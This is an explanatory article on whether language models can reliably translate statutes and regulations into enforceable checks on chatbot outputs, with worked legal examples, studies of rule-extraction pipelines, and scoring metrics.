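# Can language models reliably turn laws and regulations into enforceable limits on model outputs?

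## From legal text to a limit on what a model may say

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Chatbots run on language models, and so do AI agents, which also take actions such as sending e-mail. A company that offers a chatbot or agent to the public must obey the law on advertising, privacy, medical titles and much else, so it may add an output constraint, which is a check between the model and the user that blocks, changes or flags what the model says or does when that would break a rule. Companies and researchers now also use language models to build these checks. A model reads the statute or regulation, drafts a rule from it, and often helps judge whether an output breaks that rule. The system that makes this judgement is called the checker, and it can be a model, an ordinary program or a combination of the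 two.

Turning a law into a limit on model outputs takes three steps: converting the legal text into a rule, applying the rule to the facts of a case to reach a verdict, and allowing or blocking the output based on that verdict. Lawyers have a common framework for the first two steps, called IRAC. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes it as finding the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts, and stating the conclusion. A lawyer's memo can end there, but a checker also has to act on the conclusion, usually within seconds.

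### One prohibition, followed through

Section 21 of the United Kingdom's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* restricts investment advertising. A person acting in the course of business must not "communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity". A numbered unit of law like this is called a provision, and the conditions that must hold for it to apply are called its elements. Section 21 has four elements: the person acts in the course of business, the person communicates something, the communication is an invitation or inducement, and it concerns investment activity.

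The ban does not apply if the person is "authorised", meaning that a regulator has given the firm permission to do financial business, or if an authorised person has approved the content. It covers a message from outside the United Kingdom only if the message can have an effect there. "Investment" includes any asset, right or interest, but the ban covers only the kinds that the Treasury specifies in a separate order, *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Financial Promotion) Order 2005*.

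Suppose a retailer in Manchester without authorisation runs a shopping chatbot that writes to a customer in Leeds, "Shares in our sister company have doubled this year. Buy today and we will waive the fee." Section 21 does not mention chatbots. The duty falls on the retailer, which meets it by constraining the chatbot. Some newer laws address AI products more directly. California's AB 489, which the governor approved in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), concerns AI misrepresented as a licensed health professional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes a ban on terms that falsely imply a health care licence, both in an AI product's advertising and in its functionality.

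**Text to rule.** Written out for a checker, section 21 becomes something like this:

> Breach if: in business AND communicates AND (invitation OR inducement) AND investment activity AND NOT (authorised OR approved OR exempt by Treasury order) AND (sent from the UK OR capable of having an effect there).

A drafter who doesn't read the Treasury order will miss its exemptions, and one who works from the original text of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* will miss a later amendment. By June 2024 the Act also covered invitations to engage in "claims management activity", roughly the business of pursuing compensation for other people. A rule based on the original text would let a chatbot solicit compensation claims.

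Errors in small logical words do as much damage. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, turn ten provisions of European Union law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. They then used a solver, a program that searches combinations of true and false, to find cases where two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, roughly half gave different answers in at least one case. EU law, for example, protects consumers against unfair terms that they did not individually negotiate, but Kimi K2.5 joined two conditions for this with "and" when either was enough. In the test scenario, a gym manager improvises a clause capping the gym's liability for injuries and cannot prove that the member negotiated it. Under Kimi's version of the rule, the member loses the protection.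 The models saw only the text of each article, without the definitions and court decisions that a lawyer would consult, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

**Rule and facts to verdict.** Applying even a perfect rule requires facts, and some of them are not in the output. For example, the message about the sister company doesn't show whether the retailer has authorisation, so a checker that sees only the message has to guess unless someone supplies that fact from the company's records. Other facts require classification, such as whether "Buy today" is an inducement. The checker must then combine the answers correctly, which gets harder when exceptions have their own exceptions.

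*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on an invented law about spacecraft crews. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies, yet Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant on all three runs, while GPT-5.4 answered correctly each time. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, an error rate of 10 percent. By April the rate had fallen to 1.5 percent, so the result is more useful as an example of a kind of mistake than as a measure of any current model. Simpson, Kozak and Doake work for Aethis, a company that develops a competing rule engine. That engine's perfect score means little by itself, because the benchmark scored it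 against the same formal rules it was running.

Even when the checker correctly finds a breach, the software must block the message before the customer sees it. If the chatbot displays each word as the model produces it, the customer may have read the offer before the checker finishes. If the software only flags the message for a compliance officer, the retailer has still communicated the offer, and section 21 forbids the communication itself. A filter can also block too much, for example by stopping the chatbot from explaining what a share is.

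A rule can also exist in code without any software to run it. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) describes a system for medical research across several hospitals. A language model helps draft access rules, and separate software enforces them at each site. The model could draft in either of two policy languages, but the enforcing software's support for one of them, Rego, was still under development.

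### Rules, standards and whose rule it is

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, in contrast with "standard". A rule states exactly what triggers it, as a 30-day limit does. A standard, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care, leaves judgement to whoever applies it. Rules suit computers better, though exact wording does not remove all doubt. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), wrote that legal language has an open texture, meaning that words have clear cases and uncertain borders. English judges once had to decide whether a drunk man wheeling a bicycle was "in charge of a carriage". The word "inducement" also has uncertain borders. "Buy today and we will waive the fee" is an inducement and a dictionary definition of a share is not, but "many of our customers have done well from this fund" is uncertain.

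Sometimes a law is hard to translate because its sentence structure is ambiguous. In Vernie and Grabmair's study, eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for the police, based on their faces. The answer depends on whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or covers only lawfully acquired data, and the European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about this. More careful translation would not settle the question, but there are separate methods for deciding which reading to adopt.

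The source of a rule matters as much as its wording. An act of parliament and the orders made under it are legally binding. Official guidance explains the law or recommends a way of complying; the explanatory notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, for example, summarise section 21 but are not part of the Act. A company's own policy ("never mention individual shares") binds its staff and its chatbot because the company chose it. In practice, the three come mixed together. A table of privacy frameworks by Kokash and colleagues lists the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the American health privacy law HIPAA alongside American cybersecurity guidance, and their medical scenario adds the policies of individual institutions. Companies often prefer to enforce a policy that is stricter and simpler than the law. That can be sensible, but a high score at enforcing such a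 policy doesn't show how well a system enforces the law itself.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

A reliable checker should have four properties. Its rule should include every element and exception in the legal text and add nothing. Its verdicts should match expert judgement on real cases. It should give similar cases similar verdicts, including when the same case is submitted again a month later. Finally, its verdicts should take effect, so that the system blocks forbidden outputs and lets lawful ones through.

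A system can be consistent without being correct. A compiled rule is one translated into code or formal logic that a computer executes the same way every time, so it treats like cases alike. If the translation is wrong, the rule is wrong every time, as Simpson and colleagues concede about their own engine. A language model can also be consistently wrong. When Simpson and colleagues retested Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed, all 70 answers were wrong, so taking a majority vote over repeated answers would not have helped.

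Consistency can also lapse without notice. GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6 to 100 percent between March and April 2026, though the model's name and the prompt stayed the same. Despite the improvement, a company that tested its checker in March was running a different one in April.

A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the rule behind it is correct. In the gym case, the model GLM-5.1 reached the right result even though its rule misread the definition of a negotiated term, an error that could produce a wrong result on other facts. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, had human experts check separately whether the code covered all relevant legal conditions, preserved the facts of the case, ran without errors, and gave an answer that agreed with the reference answer.

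### Scoring a checker

Studies quantify a checker's agreement with experts more often than any other property. They score the checker against the experts' judgements, which are called reference labels. Here is an invented example with 100 chatbot outputs.

| | Expert: violation | Expert: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Checker passes | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

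The checker's verdict matches the expert's on 94 of 100 outputs, but a checker that never flagged anything would match on 90. Most studies therefore report other figures.

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real violations, here 8 of 12, or 0.67, so one in three flagged messages is lawful. Recall is the share of real violations that the checker flags, here 8 of 10, or 0.80, so two unlawful messages go out. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 also weights both types of error equally, which may not suit a bank facing a fine.

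Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The expert finds violations in 10 percent of outputs and the checker in 12 percent, so two judges who labelled at random at those rates would agree 80.4 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88). Kappa divides the observed agreement beyond that level by the maximum possible agreement beyond it, which gives (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.69. For the checker that never flags, kappa is 0. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is 0.70 here. Researchers tend to use alpha when they have more than two judges or when some judges skipped some items. Both measures can also compare two human experts, and a low value in that case suggests that the reference labels may be unreliable.

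### The British Nationality Act as a program

The idea of running a statute on a computer is much older than language models. In 1983 a group at Imperial College London chose the British Nationality Act 1981 for an experiment because it was fairly self-contained and courts had not yet begun to interpret it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into a logic program that July and August, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result.

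They used Prolog, a programming language whose statements have the form "A if B and C". To determine whether Peter is a citizen, the program worked backwards from that conclusion to its conditions, looked for rules that would establish each one, and asked the user for the remaining facts, such as when Peter was born and who his father is. It could then display the chain of rules behind its answer. The whole Act came to about 500 rules, and a demonstration version with about 150 ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

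Sergot and colleagues found early on that a mechanical translation could reverse a rule's effect. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a citizen or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown". In Prolog, "not" ordinarily means that the program has failed to prove something. When a baby's parents were unknown, the program could not prove that either parent qualified, concluded that neither did, and denied citizenship to the child the clause protects. The group rewrote the rule to fix this. For vague phrases such as "good character", they had the program give a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They stressed that they aimed only to apply regulations mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning.

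Critics thought even the modest version misunderstood what law is. Philip Leith attacked logic programming in law in a 1986 paper and returned to the subject in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). There he argues that law develops out of confrontation between parties who each have a reading to defend, and he asks whether anyone can imagine two litigants presenting a judge with rival printouts. The barristers in his research valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules. Another critic, Moles, held that "Law is not rules", as Bench-Capon (1994) reports. Leith was a party to the dispute, but a more detached assessment, COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), supports some of his criticism. The program contains no case law, and it leaves vague concepts to the user, although only courts and tribunals can settle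 their meaning with authority. The Act also suited the experiment, whose success did not transfer readily to areas of law where interpretation matters more.

Before language models, people like Sadri translated laws by hand. Researchers had tried to parse tax law automatically, but *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) recounts that it was too complex for their software. Language models can now do some of this translation. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes hand translation of whole tax codes as a constraint on the method, and reports that OpenAI's o3 did best when it translated both the statute and the case itself. Results are still uneven. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues found that direct translation into Prolog was correct for 60 percent of the traffic rules they tested,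 and that a prompt leading the model through four stages raised this to 75 percent.

The models also take in more text at once than earlier compliance software, which mostly worked sentence by sentence. *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single sentence can lack necessary context. A sentence beginning "These measures include" is useless without the one before it, and a permission that depends on "subsection (3)" means little to a reader who cannot see that subsection. In the paper's preliminary tests, on models including GPT-4-turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, moving from sentences to paragraphs improved accuracy by as much as 40 percent.

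A language model will also answer the questions that the 1983 program left to its user. For example, it will classify a message about shares as an inducement or not and give reasons, but its answer has no more legal authority than the user's did.

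## Selecting the provisions and extracting the rules

The first step is to decide which provisions a check on outputs could enforce, because most of what a law regulates never appears in a chatbot's answers. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort sentences from three EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The model labelled 1,402 sentences as duties or prohibitions, only 84 of them as prohibitions. The rest require an organisation to do something, such as keep a record, or a system to have some quality, such as resilience.

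### What a checker would have to see

Bans on content are the easiest provisions to enforce because the breach is in the output itself. California's ban on terms that falsely imply a health care licence is close to a pure example. A chatbot holds no licence, so if it calls itself a doctor, a checker can usually identify the breach without further facts.

A system breaches a duty to disclose by leaving something out. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes have needed a label, and AI-generated content has needed a machine-readable mark. Software can often meet such a duty by adding the notice itself, without judging anything. A checker that looks for missing notices has to see the whole conversation, or it will flag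 the tenth answer for lacking a notice that the user saw in the first. It may also need to know when the system went on the market, because systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. An unmarked picture generated in October could therefore put a system launched in September in breach, but not one launched in July.

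Other duties depend on facts outside the text being checked. Section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* depends on whether the firm is authorised, and privacy laws often depend on whether a person has consented. Unless the checker can access a record of the fact, the company has to block the whole category of output or allow all of it.

An output check can't enforce duties of process, such as the GDPR's requirement that companies keep a record of how they process personal data, because a chatbot's answers can't show whether the record exists. Such provisions don't belong in the check, though the company still has to comply with them.

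One provision can combine several of these, so it is safer to sort the elements than the provisions.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude one. The EU's ban on these apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is about as close as any legislature has come to a law on AI outputs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act as point (ba). Point (ba) prohibits marketing, launching or using an AI system that produces realistic images, video, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) is a parallel ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law recognises a defence, which can cover testing whether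 a system complies.

Two further paragraphs, 1a and 1b, narrow the ban considerably. For a provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, point (ba) comes out roughly like this:

> Breach if: markets or launches the system AND the system generates or manipulates material that is (realistic AND of an identifiable person AND (intimate parts OR sexually explicit activity) AND NOT with valid consent) AND (this is the system's intended purpose OR (this is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome AND NOT adequate safeguards)).

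An edit to a picture counts as manipulation only if it exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity, so changing the background of an existing nude photograph is lawful under this provision.

A classifier can judge some of these elements from the picture. It can detect intimate parts and make a reasonable estimate of whether the image is "realistic", which the regulation's introductory recitals define as a credible depiction of the person's face, voice or body, whatever the setting. It will have more trouble with "identifiable", because a face it doesn't recognise may belong to a neighbour whose photograph the user has just uploaded. The picture can't show whether the person consented, but under the recitals a system designed to make such images should have a reliable way of collecting and proving consent, and a checker could consult that record. A company that offers a general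 image generator is more likely to block every realistic nude of anyone who might be real, which would also block some lawful medical images.

The recitals list possible safeguards, including refusal training, output controls and content filters, and treat them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the forbidden material. The ban on providers therefore depends partly on the quality of their safeguards, and a single generated or blocked image is not enough to show whether a provider complies. For deployers, roughly the people and firms who use the system professionally, the ban depends on their purpose instead, so it does not cover accidental generation.

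The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission will take comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, so a company that extracts the rule in December 2026 does so before the guidelines are final.

### One clause through the P2T pipeline

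Once someone has chosen the provisions, a language model can draft the rules. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) built Policy-to-Tests (P2T), a six-step pipeline that turns a policy document into a file of structured rules. Other software must then enforce those rules or test a system against them. One example is Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to correct bias. The provider had to meet several conditions. Under point (a), it could use sensitive data only if other data would not work. Under point (f), its records had to explain why the sensitive data was strictly necessary and why other data would not work.

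The first step strips out boilerplate and cuts the document into passages, each with an identifier that links later results to the source. Datla and colleagues tried single sentences, sentences with their neighbours, and whole paragraphs. Single sentences gave incomplete rules when a qualification came in the next sentence. Sentences with their neighbours led the model to restate the same rule because the passages overlapped. Paragraphs worked best, which fits what Hassani and colleagues found.

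The optional second step is a filter that doesn't use a language model. It looks for words of obligation, exceptions, deadlines, thresholds and cross-references, and gives less weight to definitions. This saves money, but the filter can miss a duty that lacks the usual words or is spread across several bullet points.

In the third step, a language model writes the rules, using examples and a fixed format. Datla and colleagues print only the requirements that the model extracted from Article 10(5). The other entries below illustrate how the two points would fit the format.

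| Field | Point (a) | Point (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AI Act, Article 10(5)(a) | AI Act, Article 10(5)(f) |
| Scope | Providers; sensitive personal data; high-risk systems | The same |
| Hazard | Needless use of sensitive data | The same |
| Conditions | The provider uses such data to correct bias | The same |
| Exceptions | None | None |
| Requirement | Verify and document that other data would not suffice | State in the records why the data was necessary and alternatives would not work |
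| Evidence named in the clause | None | Records of processing activities |
| Testable from | A signed statement | A signed statement or the records |

A second model call then checks for faults such as an empty scope or a requirement that conflicts with its exception, and a third makes small repairs. Three more checks are optional. One requires verifiable evidence for each rule, another uses a solver to find rules that require and forbid the same thing, and the last rewords the clause slightly to see whether the extracted rule changes.

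The fourth step removes duplicates, first by comparing fields and then by comparing meanings. It merged the two rules in the table on the ground that they express a single obligation. This looks like a mistake, because a provider who records a false reason complies with point (f) but breaches point (a), and one who has a good reason but doesn't record it complies with point (a) but breaches point (f). Extraction also changed the wording. The model's version of point (a) mentions documents, which the original does not, and its version of point (f) has "necessary" where the law has "strictly necessary".

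In the fifth step, a model decides whether each rule has an objective pass or fail test and where the evidence would come from, such as inputs and outputs, logs, data or signed statements. The sixth step produces trial prompts for the rules that can be tested from inputs and outputs. Some prompts are harmless and others are designed to provoke a violation.

In July 2026, the regulation that introduced the nudification ban deleted Article 10(5), the clause in the worked example, and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. The new article also lets deployers and the providers of other AI systems use sensitive data on the same terms. A rule file from 2025 would now cite a deleted paragraph and apply to too few companies.

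### How many rules an output check could use

Datla and colleagues ran the pipeline on parts of two laws, on a voluntary risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, and on a Microsoft company standard.

| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Checkable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
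| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |

These four rows add up to 385 unique rules, 45 of them checkable from inputs and outputs. (The printed total of 427 apparently includes a fifth document of 42 rules, which has no row.) The AI Act's count is zero because the selected articles, 8 to 15, consist almost entirely of duties about process for high-risk systems, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The articles on banned practices and on disclosure would probably have yielded some checkable rules. HIPAA restricts what an organisation may reveal, and 40 percent of its rules could apply to a chatbot's answers. That figure may be too high, because a model assigned the labels and a rule about revealing patient data can still depend on whether the patient agreed.

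### Did the rules match human work?

Datla and colleagues conclude that the extracted rules closely match strong human baselines. The evidence is reasonably good for finding the right passages. F1 ranged from 0.75 for HIPAA to 0.84 for the Microsoft standard, though the 0.79 for the AI Act cannot be right as defined. The pipeline found only 55 percent of the passages that humans had marked in the Act, and F1 cannot exceed 0.71 with recall that low.

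The content of the rules matched much less well. For each passage, the researchers compared the pipeline's fields with the human ones. The fields for actor, type of data and context scored 1 if the two lists shared any item, and a language model rated the similarity of most other fields from 0 to 1. The average score ranged from 0.24 to 0.30 across the documents. Part of the shortfall may come from passages that the pipeline missed. If those counted as zero, the average for the passages it found would be between 0.34 and 0.44, which is still not a close match.

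A stronger model narrowed the gap only a little. With GPT-5-mini and the extra fault-finding and repair calls, F1 for passages reached 0.98 and average field similarity reached 0.39. These figures correspond to fractions of 71, the number of human-marked passages in the Microsoft standard, so the test probably used company policy rather than law. Similarity was 0.56 for requirements and 0.43 for conditions. It was 0.93 for exceptions, perhaps because most rules have none and two empty fields count as a match. The extra calls did not help consistently, and with GPT-4o-mini they lowered the similarity of requirements from 0.40 to 0.27.

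A human's score is also hard to estimate. Datla and colleagues had two people label each passage independently, and report agreement of 0.83 (kappa) on whether a passage contains a rule but only 0.63 (alpha) on whom the rule binds. They do not use the pipeline's similarity measure to compare one person's rules with another's, so there is no human baseline for the pipeline's 0.24 to 0.30. The annotators may also have started from the pipeline's output. Their set contains 51, 117, 77 and 140 rules for the four documents, exactly the numbers of unique rules that the pipeline produced, and two teams working separately would be unlikely to match on all four counts. If the annotators did start from the pipeline's output, the comparison would tend to overstate how well the pipeline performs.

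The savings are still large. Processing all four documents cost about $20. For the AI Act articles, the pipeline took around an hour and cost $3.50, while experienced annotators would need an estimated four to seven hours. A lawyer who must then correct most of the conditions will use up some of the time saved.

### An agent with and without the extracted rules

In an appendix, Datla and colleagues tested whether such rules change an assistant's behaviour. They coded three HIPAA rules as output checks in NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit. The rules covered permitted uses of patient information, genetic information in insurance underwriting, and payment for marketing. They then gave 60 prompts to an assistant with and without the checks, and a language model judged whether each answer broke a rule. They do not name the model behind the assistant.

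| Prompts | Violations without checks | Violations with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (20) | 2% | 0% |
| Disguised requests (20) | 58% | 8% |
| Requests built from several parts (20) | 42% | 6% |
| All (60) | 34% | 5% |

The drop is large, but the judge worked from a written description of the rule, not from the law. If the extraction had omitted a condition, the checks and the judge could both have missed it. The test also counted only violations, so an assistant that refused every request would have had a perfect score, and the table cannot show how many lawful answers the checks blocked. The test covered only three of the 31 rules that the pipeline classified as checkable.

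### Fixing the fields by hand

P2T lets the model decide which rules a document contains. Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tried that first and abandoned it. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises their four experiments from June 2024 to February 2025. The experiments used the eligibility policy for SNAP, the main American food-assistance programme, and for Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. They covered both programmes in California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, SNAP alone in Alaska and Medicaid alone in Oklahoma. These rules determine who receives benefits, not what a chatbot may say, but extracting them is the same kind of task.

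In the first experiment, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o answered eligibility questions. All three did better when asked about one criterion at a time than when asked for the full list, and none was clearly better than the others. In the second experiment, GPT-4o also received the official policy documents. Its answers were then generally accurate, but they often left out relevant conditions or included irrelevant ones. The omissions are the greater danger for a checker, because a rule that lacks a condition can look correct to anyone who doesn't have the source open.

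The third experiment is the closest to P2T. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to find the rules in a document, small changes in the prompt changed the result. They therefore wrote a template by hand, with fixed slots for items such as income limits, citizenship and age, and asked the model only to fill in the values. Without the documents, it got 0 percent of the income and asset limits right in every state, and 100 percent of the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less from state to state. Supplying the documents largely fixed the errors in the limits. The 0 percent therefore reflects the problem of relying on a model's memory more than its ability to read, and GPT-4o is well behind current models.

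In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o wrote eligibility software in three ways. A simple prompt produced code that ran unreliably and gave wrong results. A detailed prompt, revised to correct the faults of the first attempt, produced code that ran better and was partly correct. The third method went in stages, from policy excerpt to summary to outline to code, and the final program did not run because mistakes at one stage carried over into the next. But Zin and colleagues got better Prolog from a staged prompt. The tasks and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Georgetown result is a reason to check each stage before starting the next.

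With a template, the model can fill only the slots that someone thought to include. Templates suit benefits programmes because every state has an income limit. A statute that no one has analysed has no template yet. The Georgetown team, made up of computer science students and researchers with general policy knowledge, suggested involving policy experts in writing better templates.

### Extracting duties from three EU laws

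Dal Pont and colleagues chose a middle course, with fixed slots that suit any legal duty. Ordinary software first collects every sentence containing "shall", "must", "should", "has" or "have to". Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then classifies each sentence by whether it imposes a duty or prohibition or does something else, such as defining a term, granting a right, permitting something or creating a legal status. For example, the Digital Services Act sentence saying that a national coordinator "shall be responsible" for supervision gives an office its powers and does not order anyone to act.

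For each duty, the model then names who must act, what they must do, what the action applies to, how they must do it, who benefits, and any preconditions, including exceptions. It must also label each answer as stated in the sentence, inferred from nearby text, taken from a cited provision, or supplied from background knowledge. Early tests suggested that this labelling reduced invented answers.

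The nudification ban illustrates the problem with selecting provisions by keyword. Paragraph 1b of Article 5 contains "shall not" but only defines manipulation. Paragraph 1a, which contains the conditions about purpose and safeguards, has none of the search words, so the software would skip it. The model might still extract those conditions, because its prompt includes the surrounding article, but Dal Pont and colleagues did not evaluate the keyword step. They also left time limits and the connectors "and" and "or" out of their format. In Vernie and Grabmair's study, a wrong connector left the gym member without protection.

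Four legal experts who had not worked on the system reviewed random samples of 30 sentences from each law, two experts to a sentence. The model sorted 84 percent of the sentences correctly. Its accuracy on the parts of each duty varied more:

| Part of the duty | AI Act | Digital Services Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| What they must do | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
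| How they must do it | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Preconditions and exceptions | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

The model probably did best on the AI Act because Dal Pont and colleagues took most of the examples in their prompt from it. The figures are rough because they are based on so few sentences, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the GDPR's preconditions runs from 0.29 to 0.62. As in P2T, the model was better at naming the party and the action than at stating the conditions. A checker that misses a condition will flag lawful outputs or pass unlawful ones.

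However, the 0.45 is low mainly because Dal Pont and colleagues counted an answer as wrong whenever the two experts disagreed about it. On the GDPR's preconditions, both experts accepted the model's answer in 45 percent of cases, both rejected it in about 3 percent, and they disagreed about the other 52 percent. Dal Pont and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to their own broad definition of a precondition, and clearer instructions might reduce it. Until then, anyone building a checker from these sentences has to choose between two lawyers' readings about half the time.

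## Settling what an ambiguous provision means

In 2013, researchers from Samford University and West Point reported an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated enforcement of the same speed limits. Each programmer spent two weeks working alone on software that compared a car's speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. The speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer during an hour-long commute, and the researchers supplied a matching file of speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave others a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

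The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programmers all had the same data, but their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. The law didn't tell them how to count offences. If the sensor takes a reading every second and the car stays slightly over the limit for a minute, one program could issue 60 tickets for 60 offences, and another could issue one ticket for one continuous offence. A program that allowed 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit, as most police officers do, might issue none. The programmers also had to decide whether speeding for longer made the offence more serious. Hills added a further complication, because they pushed the car over the limit even when the cruise control was set at the limit.

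According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. All but one said no, and that one would agree if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

### Where the doubt comes from

Most provisions that apply to chatbots are less exact than a speed limit. The remedy for an unclear provision depends on why it is unclear.

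A vague term has one meaning, but exactly what it covers is uncertain. Examples are "inducement" and "sufficient acknowledgment", the latter being one of the phrases in Australia's Copyright Act that troubled the lawyers in Witt, Huggins and colleagues' *Encoding legislation* (2023). Decided cases and worked examples reduce the uncertainty, but new borderline cases will keep arising.

An ambiguous word or sentence has two or more separate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Sentence structure can also be ambiguous, as in the AI Act's disputed exception for law enforcement. Someone with authority can resolve an ambiguity for every later case by picking one reading.

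A gap is a question that the text doesn't address, such as how many offences a minute of speeding amounts to. Some gaps appear only when a computer takes over enforcement. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so nobody had needed to answer that question before.

Finally, legislators leave some standards open on purpose, for example so that a law will still work when technology changes. The Australian Act lists matters that a court must consider when deciding whether someone authorised a copyright infringement, but the word "include" introduces the list, so a court may also consider other matters. A programmer who codes only the listed matters closes a list that parliament left open. Replacing "reasonable" with a number makes the checker easier to build, but it also discards the legislature's choice to leave the standard open.

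### What a company can do about it

If the Manchester retailer's chatbot writes a borderline message such as "Many of our customers have done well from this fund", the retailer has four main ways to deal with the doubt.

It can rewrite its own rule, for instance to block any statement about the past returns of a named investment. This removes most of the ambiguity from what the checker has to decide, but the statute is as ambiguous as before, and a court will still ask whether the message was an inducement.

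The retailer can also fix a method of interpretation, as courts do. The method can be narrow, based on the literal words, or broad, based on what the provision is for. Australian courts consider text, context and purpose together, and Witt and colleagues turned this into a procedure for programmers. The programmer reads the provision, then the rest of the Act and its definitions, then considers parliament's purpose. If doubt remains, the programmer applies the courts' standard presumptions about wording. The programmer then returns to the text, writes the code and tests it against decided cases.

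Agreeing on vocabulary beforehand also helps, but it leaves many differences. Witt and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants separately translate the same copyright provisions into code, and on average only 4 percent of their terms matched. The next week, the assistants spent two hours agreeing on terms before coding different provisions, and the overlap rose to 58 percent. Only 1 percent of their finished rules matched, or 39 percent after the researchers standardized the format. Many of the remaining differences were stylistic, since the same rule can be coded in several ways, but others changed the legal meaning. For example, one coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

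The third option is to ask several models and treat disagreement as a warning. The fourth is to pass the case to a person. Witt's coders put an asterisk beside each term that needed human interpretation, with a note to consult the case law. But a customer will not wait while a lawyer reads the cases, so the retailer would have to withhold the message or send a safer one.

Involving a lawyer at the design stage does not guarantee that a tool will apply the law correctly. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into an advice tool. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even these teams' tools mostly gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. Practising bankruptcy lawyers might have done better, but the main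 problem was that the two professions approached the task differently and could not reconcile their approaches.

### Measuring disagreement

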